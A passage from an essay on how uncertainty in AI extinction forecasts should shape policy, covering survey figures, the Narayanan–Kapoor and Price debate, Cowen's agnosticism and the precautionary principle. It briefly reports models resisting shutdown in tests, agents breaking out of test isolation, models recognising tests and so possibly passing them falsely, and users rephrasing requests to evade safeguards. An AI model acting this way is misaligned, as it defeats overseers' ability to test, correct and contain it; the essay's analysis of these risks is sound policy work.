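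Any single figure also discards information. An official who sees only the median forecast can't tell how much experts disagree or how uncertain each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for roughly half the variation in forecasts about AI.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

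Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use these figures at all. They do not object to forecasting extinction from AI as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they argue that nobody can justify any particular probability.

Insurers can justify their probabilities by pointing to past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to justify a probability. Asteroid researchers have never observed an extinction-level impact either, but they can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small ones. AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers", and in the 2022 tournament those judgments varied widely. An AI expert at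 the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least a hundred times the figure given by a superforecaster at the 25th.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on track records to decide whose judgment to trust, because track records can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

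Those figures depend on the setup, in which only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter. A test made up entirely of rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster correctly gave 1% to each of 300 independent events, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. So exaggeration is easier to detect than they suggest. But their other point still holds, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

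They also worry about how officials will use the numbers. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but that 1% would be a guess. They prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can still be useful for policy.

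The philosopher Huw Price had put a stronger opposing case the year before, in response to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. For a sense of how low the bar should be, he turned to commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and called this a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk for a technology that could end the species. (The comparison is loose, since one flight and the whole future of AI are very different units.)

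Price's principle removes much of the difficulty in the worked example. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of a million units instead of a thousand, the measure is worthwhile at any probability above 0.001%. The median and the mean are both well above that, so the official no longer needs a precise figure. But the decision now depends mostly on the size of the loss, which is largely a value judgment. Some people count only those alive today, while others include everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the second view to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is.

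Price puts the burden of proof on those who would set the risk aside, because being wrong could mean losing everything, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions disadvantage people who may reasonably reject the forecast. They also disagree about whose opinion counts as evidence. Price sees warnings from leading AI scientists as a reason to take the risk seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people tend to enter AI research because they already believe it will change the world, which makes them more likely to expect a disaster too.

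Price has the better argument about attention and low-cost precautions, but it doesn't extend to costly restrictions. In the million-unit example, raising the cost of the measure from 1 unit to 1,000 brings the break-even probability back to 1%, where the choice of average matters again. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but as a reader pointed out under their essay, someone who thinks the forecasts are this unreliable should be less sure of that.

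Another reader raised a problem that affects both sides. An official needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, and can't work that out from a probability of doom. The worked example assumed that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth. Climate analysts can at least compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

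### Recording where a number came from

Funtowicz and Ravetz, who introduced post-normal science, also devised NUSAP, a notation for numbers of doubtful quality named after its five entries (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree). The pedigree is a graded account of how the number was produced, with criteria such as its empirical basis and degree of validation. Van der Sluijs compared NUSAP to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. The entries for the 2023 survey of AI researchers might read as follows. The assessment and grades are illustrative.

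| Entry | What it records | The 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure itself | 5 (median) |
| Unit | What the figure measures | Per cent; personal probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline |
| Spread | The range of values | 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of answers; mean 16.2% |
| Assessment | Expert judgment of reliability | Low |
| Pedigree: proxy | How directly the figure measures the thing of interest | Weak; opinions stand in for the risk |
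| Pedigree: empirical basis | The data behind it | Very weak; no past cases |
| Pedigree: method | The rigour of the procedure | Moderate; large sample, but sensitive to wording |
| Pedigree: theory | How well people understand the process | Weak; no accepted model |
| Pedigree: validation | Checks against outcomes | None |

PBL's *Sorts and locations of uncertainty addressed* describes a 2001 protocol by Risbey and colleagues that elicits the pedigree of a quantity together with the experts' probabilities. A survey of AI researchers could do the same by asking respondents what they based their estimate on and what they assumed about regulation.

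The grades are judgments too, and they don't settle whether an official should act. But they would help an official compare two risks of 5%, such as a flood estimate based on a century of river levels and the survey figure for AI. Rewording the questionnaire could change the AI figure but not the flood estimate.

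## Magnifying doubt, checking claims, and deciding with uncertainty in view

Some people look for uncertainty because they can use it, which Curry and Webster called detection. Curry's 2010 post describes three kinds of detective. The researcher challenges accepted claims to learn something new. The auditor checks that work is transparent and of good quality. The merchant of doubt, for financial or ideological reasons, distorts and magnifies uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

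AI has examples of the first two types. The testers who noticed that models could recognise tests were researchers, and METR acted as an auditor when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Merchants of doubt are harder to identify because Curry defined them partly by motive. A reader of her post asked about someone who honestly thinks that there is a lot of doubt and that action is expensive. That person would also argue for delay, but without distorting anything.

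Critics have classed Curry's own statements in different ways. Lemonick (2010) wrote in *Scientific American* that her doubts might have passed for normal scientific argument if she had whispered them at a conference. Many colleagues saw a betrayal because she published them on sceptics' websites. Skeptical Science's *The Certainty Monster vs. The Uncertainty Ewok* accuses her of exaggerating the uncertainties. To be a merchant of doubt, she would also need the motive, which exaggeration alone doesn't prove.

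The same thing could easily happen with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether today's AI capabilities will lead to a loss of control (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A lobbyist who repeated that to a parliamentary committee would be telling the truth, but he would mislead the committee if he left out the rest, for instance that the relevant capabilities are improving.

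Van der Sluijs thought even hostile critics were useful. They mix valid objections with baseless ones and can be unpleasant, but they have a strong incentive to find weak spots in the evidence. But according to his review, Anne Ingeborg Myhr told the Copenhagen conference that scientists who published early signs of harm from modified crops faced personal attacks in the press from supporters of the technology. Such attacks may lead other scientists to withhold the preliminary findings that early warnings depend on.

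Hostile critics of AI companies also can't find weak spots in evidence they haven't seen. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, notes that even government experts mostly get only the test data that developers choose to share.

### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen is closer to embracement, van der Sluijs's term for welcoming uncertainty. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), first published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody can forecast the effects of AI beyond the short term. No one had much idea what printing and fossil fuels would bring when they were new, and he expects AI to be a change of that kind. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction,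 as no more than a "distant possibility".

Cowen expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answered that they can't stay on the ground. Americans have lived most of their lives in physical safety and without radical technological change, and he thought this was ending whatever anyone decided about AI. Since there was no "ongoing stasis" to protect, he thought the question was whether we "at least get something for our trouble". He concluded that "we should take the plunge" because AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership, whereas waiting might let China shape the technology.

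But he supports and has funded research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so he isn't the lobbyist van der Sluijs had in mind.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Cowen was treating uncertainty as safety by arguing that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander tried to reconstruct a better argument in three ways and tested each on an imaginary 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

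The first version is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume a very low risk until someone gives a strong reason not to. But the estimate depends on what we count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. By Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor about a dozen times and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second version is that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. By that reasoning, we could make the starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want. The third is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander compared this to the early claim that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

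These are good objections, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar flaw. He would assign a probability of 50% to any statement he knew nothing about, such as "AI will kill everyone" if he knew nothing about AI. But if we divide the future into extinction, permanent dictatorship, prosperity and no great change, and know nothing about any of them, treating them equally gives extinction 25%. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, where he estimates the risk of extinction at 33% after what he calls "epistemic work".

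He also leaves out Cowen's best point, which is that the alternatives to AI are unpredictable too. That point doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely, but it isn't enough to support Cowen's conclusion, because he also needs to know that going ahead with AI is the better bet. Cowen predicts that the good "will considerably outweigh the bad", but he can't foresee that if nobody can foresee even the medium term. He also gives little attention to going ahead slowly or with conditions.

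A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* made the narrower objection that, although nobody could have predicted all that nuclear power would do to society, an engineer can still say that a particular reactor design might melt down. Some warnings about AI are specific claims like the engineer's. The commenter, who described himself as an optimist about alignment, also rejected the view that doom is nearly inevitable.

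People who confidently predict doom can make Cowen's mistake in reverse. If they argue, "Nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, so it will kill everyone," they also draw a firm conclusion from ignorance. They need a further argument that an uncontrolled AI would be lethal by default. Those who give one may be wrong, but they aren't committing this fallacy.

Cowen thinks they also deceive themselves because destruction is easier to describe than how a changed society would fit together, so the longer people argue, the more pessimistic they get. He calls the result an "illusion of predictability" and mocks nine-part arguments for catastrophe. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the whole chain has only about a 39% chance. That is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but 39% would still be terrifying, and catastrophe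 could also happen in some other way. Neither Alexander's 33% nor Price's argument for a low bar depends on doom being certain.

Both lists of responses overlook this reverse mistake. In them, people magnify uncertainty to deny a risk or excuse inaction, never to make a risk look certain. Van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, did acknowledge that campaign groups may use the same tactics as companies, and thought that researchers had simply documented this less well.

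### Acting on an inconclusive test

Assimilation has two requirements: an explicit role for uncertainty in the decision, and openness about competing positions in place of a single certain truth.

AI policy needs something like this because of the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a choice between acting early, which may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, and waiting, which may leave society exposed. The United Nations panel describes much the same dilemma, calls it "serious but not insurmountable", and points to better tests, research into the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release. The two reports aren't independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chaired the second, and the panel cites the first when it states the dilemma.

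Several developers met the first requirement in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developers could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing the models. They treated the inconclusive result as a reason to act, whereas an exorcist would have asked for more research and an adapter would have asked for a probability. In effect, they accepted the burden of proof, which the strongest versions of the precautionary principle place on anyone who proposes a risky activity.

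The rule has some gaps. It covers tests with unclear results but not tests with falsely reassuring ones, which a model could produce if it recognises that it is being tested. Developers also set their own thresholds, and no outsider is required to verify them. Users can sometimes get around the safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request or splitting it into smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess what the threshold for loss of control should be, so a developer may not know which result should trigger action.

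Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that the large developers have firmly committed to withholding a model if the required safeguards aren't ready. But each company's triggers cover only its own models and treat each type of hazard separately. Nobody has a plan for, say, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha proposed a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to given scenarios. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

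The registry would suit people who can't agree on probabilities, because they can still tell each other what they would do if a given event happened. Mengesha also recommends testing policies against hundreds of plausible futures and looking for policies that hold up in many of them. This is assimilation in practice, though few companies will like publishing their triggers, because doing so limits their freedom later and a trigger that goes off too easily loses credibility.

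### Whether consensus hides disagreement

The second requirement is harder for the United Nations panel. Its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" is to record both consensus and disagreements, and to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. People who take the assimilation approach would question whether science and policy can be kept apart so neatly. The UN General Assembly, a political body, decided what the panel may study and excluded military AI. The panel also strays into policy when it writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action".

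The panel presents its report as the "broad consensus" of its members, none of whom has to endorse every point. It sets out disagreement about economics very well. Its forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also explains that experts differ mostly over how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less over how fast AI will advance. It notes that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent elections and that others dispute this.

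The panel sets out no competing views on loss of control. It says that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems get more freedom to act, and that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. Loss of control isn't among its seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. A minister who read only this report wouldn't learn how far apart AI researchers' estimates of the risk are. Readers can't tell from the report whether the panel's members agree with each other more than researchers in general do, or whether they settled on wording that all of them could accept.

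Van der Sluijs and colleagues had made a similar criticism of the IPCC in 2010. Its chapters reported diverging views, as its rules required, but its summaries for policymakers didn't show where scientists disagreed, so a politician had to read the entire assessment to find out. Possible climate tipping points also got less prominence than they deserved, because scientists couldn't agree on how severe they would be.

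They thought this had damaged Dutch politics. When members of parliament asked about scientific uncertainty, the government replied that it existed but that policy was based on the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. Opponents of climate policy learned that attacking the science was the most effective way to fight the policy. If that is right, relying on consensus encourages merchants of doubt.

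There is still a good case for consensus. When governments set up the IPCC in 1988, studies of climate change contradicted each other, and officials needed some agreed basis for a treaty. Most governments now lack the expertise to assess the most advanced AI models, so a small country's ministry can do more with a shared baseline than with 40 separate opinions. The UN panel's co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

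Before the UN created its panel, Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI had no real process for reaching consensus. He considered the International AI Safety Report the best summary of the evidence, but said that summarising evidence is different from getting scientists to agree. He wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to build that agreement, though he acknowledged its financial dependence on industry. His model was the IPCC, whose authors argue until they agree or else report their uncertainty and alternative interpretations. Van der Sluijs and colleagues described the IPCC less kindly, but they were mainly criticising its summaries.

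Openness about disagreement also has drawbacks. Van der Sluijs and colleagues admitted that it can make people forget what scientists do agree on. One of their examples of neglected dissent was a dispute over the sun's role in climate change. A summary that gave this dispute equal space would have made the human contribution look much more doubtful than it was. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

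A panel could avoid most of this by stating in one summary what its members agree on, then where and why they differ. The UN panel has already done so for economic growth. It could do the same for loss of control in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

### When precaution applies, and what it recommends

The philosopher Matthias Kaiser offered the Copenhagen conference a test for when the precautionary principle applies. As van der Sluijs reports it, there are five conditions:

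- There are major uncertainties.
- There is some evidence of possible harm, and a scenario for it based on science.
- The harm would be significant, hard to contain and possibly irreversible.
- It would affect something important, such as human health.
- Nobody can now reduce the uncertainties much without making the harm more likely or harder to control.

An AI-assisted biological attack and a loss of control over AI both clearly meet the first, third and fourth conditions. The attack meets the second more easily. The UN panel says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, though how far this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic is poorly understood. For loss of control, models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But Bengio and colleagues found a lack of detailed threat modelling, which is roughly what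 Kaiser meant by a scenario. Their report came out before the break-ins of July to September 2026, which strengthen the evidence that agents can act outside their limits. The claim that such behaviour could lead to humans permanently losing control still rests largely on argument.

Kaiser's fifth condition is the most interesting for AI. Van der Sluijs's review gives the example of modified crops, where researchers can't fill the gaps in their knowledge without field trials, and the trials themselves might cause irreversible harm. Testing AI is risky too, because developers have to let capable agents act to find out what they will do. In 2023 it would have been natural to expect isolation to contain that risk, but isolation has failed more than once, and the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. Other uncertainties don't meet the condition. For example, a government can learn more by making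 companies disclose results they already have, which endangers nobody.

Even when the conditions are met, a government can choose a measure less strict than a ban. Kaiser's measures range from a ban under an international agreement to long-term monitoring. Between these are a moratorium until knowledge improves, a "go-slow" strategy that limits numbers for a long time, and case-by-case evaluation before each advance. Adding safeguards after an inconclusive test is a form of case-by-case evaluation, and the incident reports that California requires are a form of monitoring.

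The main objection to assimilation is that it doesn't settle which measure to choose. Van der Sluijs's own review says that the precautionary principle offers no "predetermined solution". Two governments could both be candid about the uncertainty and publish every dissenting opinion, and one could still ban advanced AI while the other only monitored it. In Spain, David Tàbara found that supporters and opponents of genetically modified crops both appealed to precaution. Each side's idea of precaution followed from the kind of society it wanted. The supporters meant checking one crop at a time, and the opponents meant reforming agriculture.

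Van der Sluijs could fairly reply that a choice between values should be recognizable as one, and that a method that produced the answer automatically would have value judgments hidden in it. But an official would still have to make the choice.

Two ideas from the same conference help a little. Henk Zandvoort argued that the less a company has to prove before it acts, the more strictly it should be liable for the damage. A government that lets developers release models without showing they are safe would then make the developers pay for any harm. But liability means little if the harm bankrupts the company or leaves nobody alive to sue it. Kaiser's standard is that a precautionary measure should make the harm much less likely or limit its extent. Monitoring can do that only if someone can step in when it finds a problem. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but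 nobody can recall one that the public has downloaded, so the case for strict checks before release is stronger for models the public can download.
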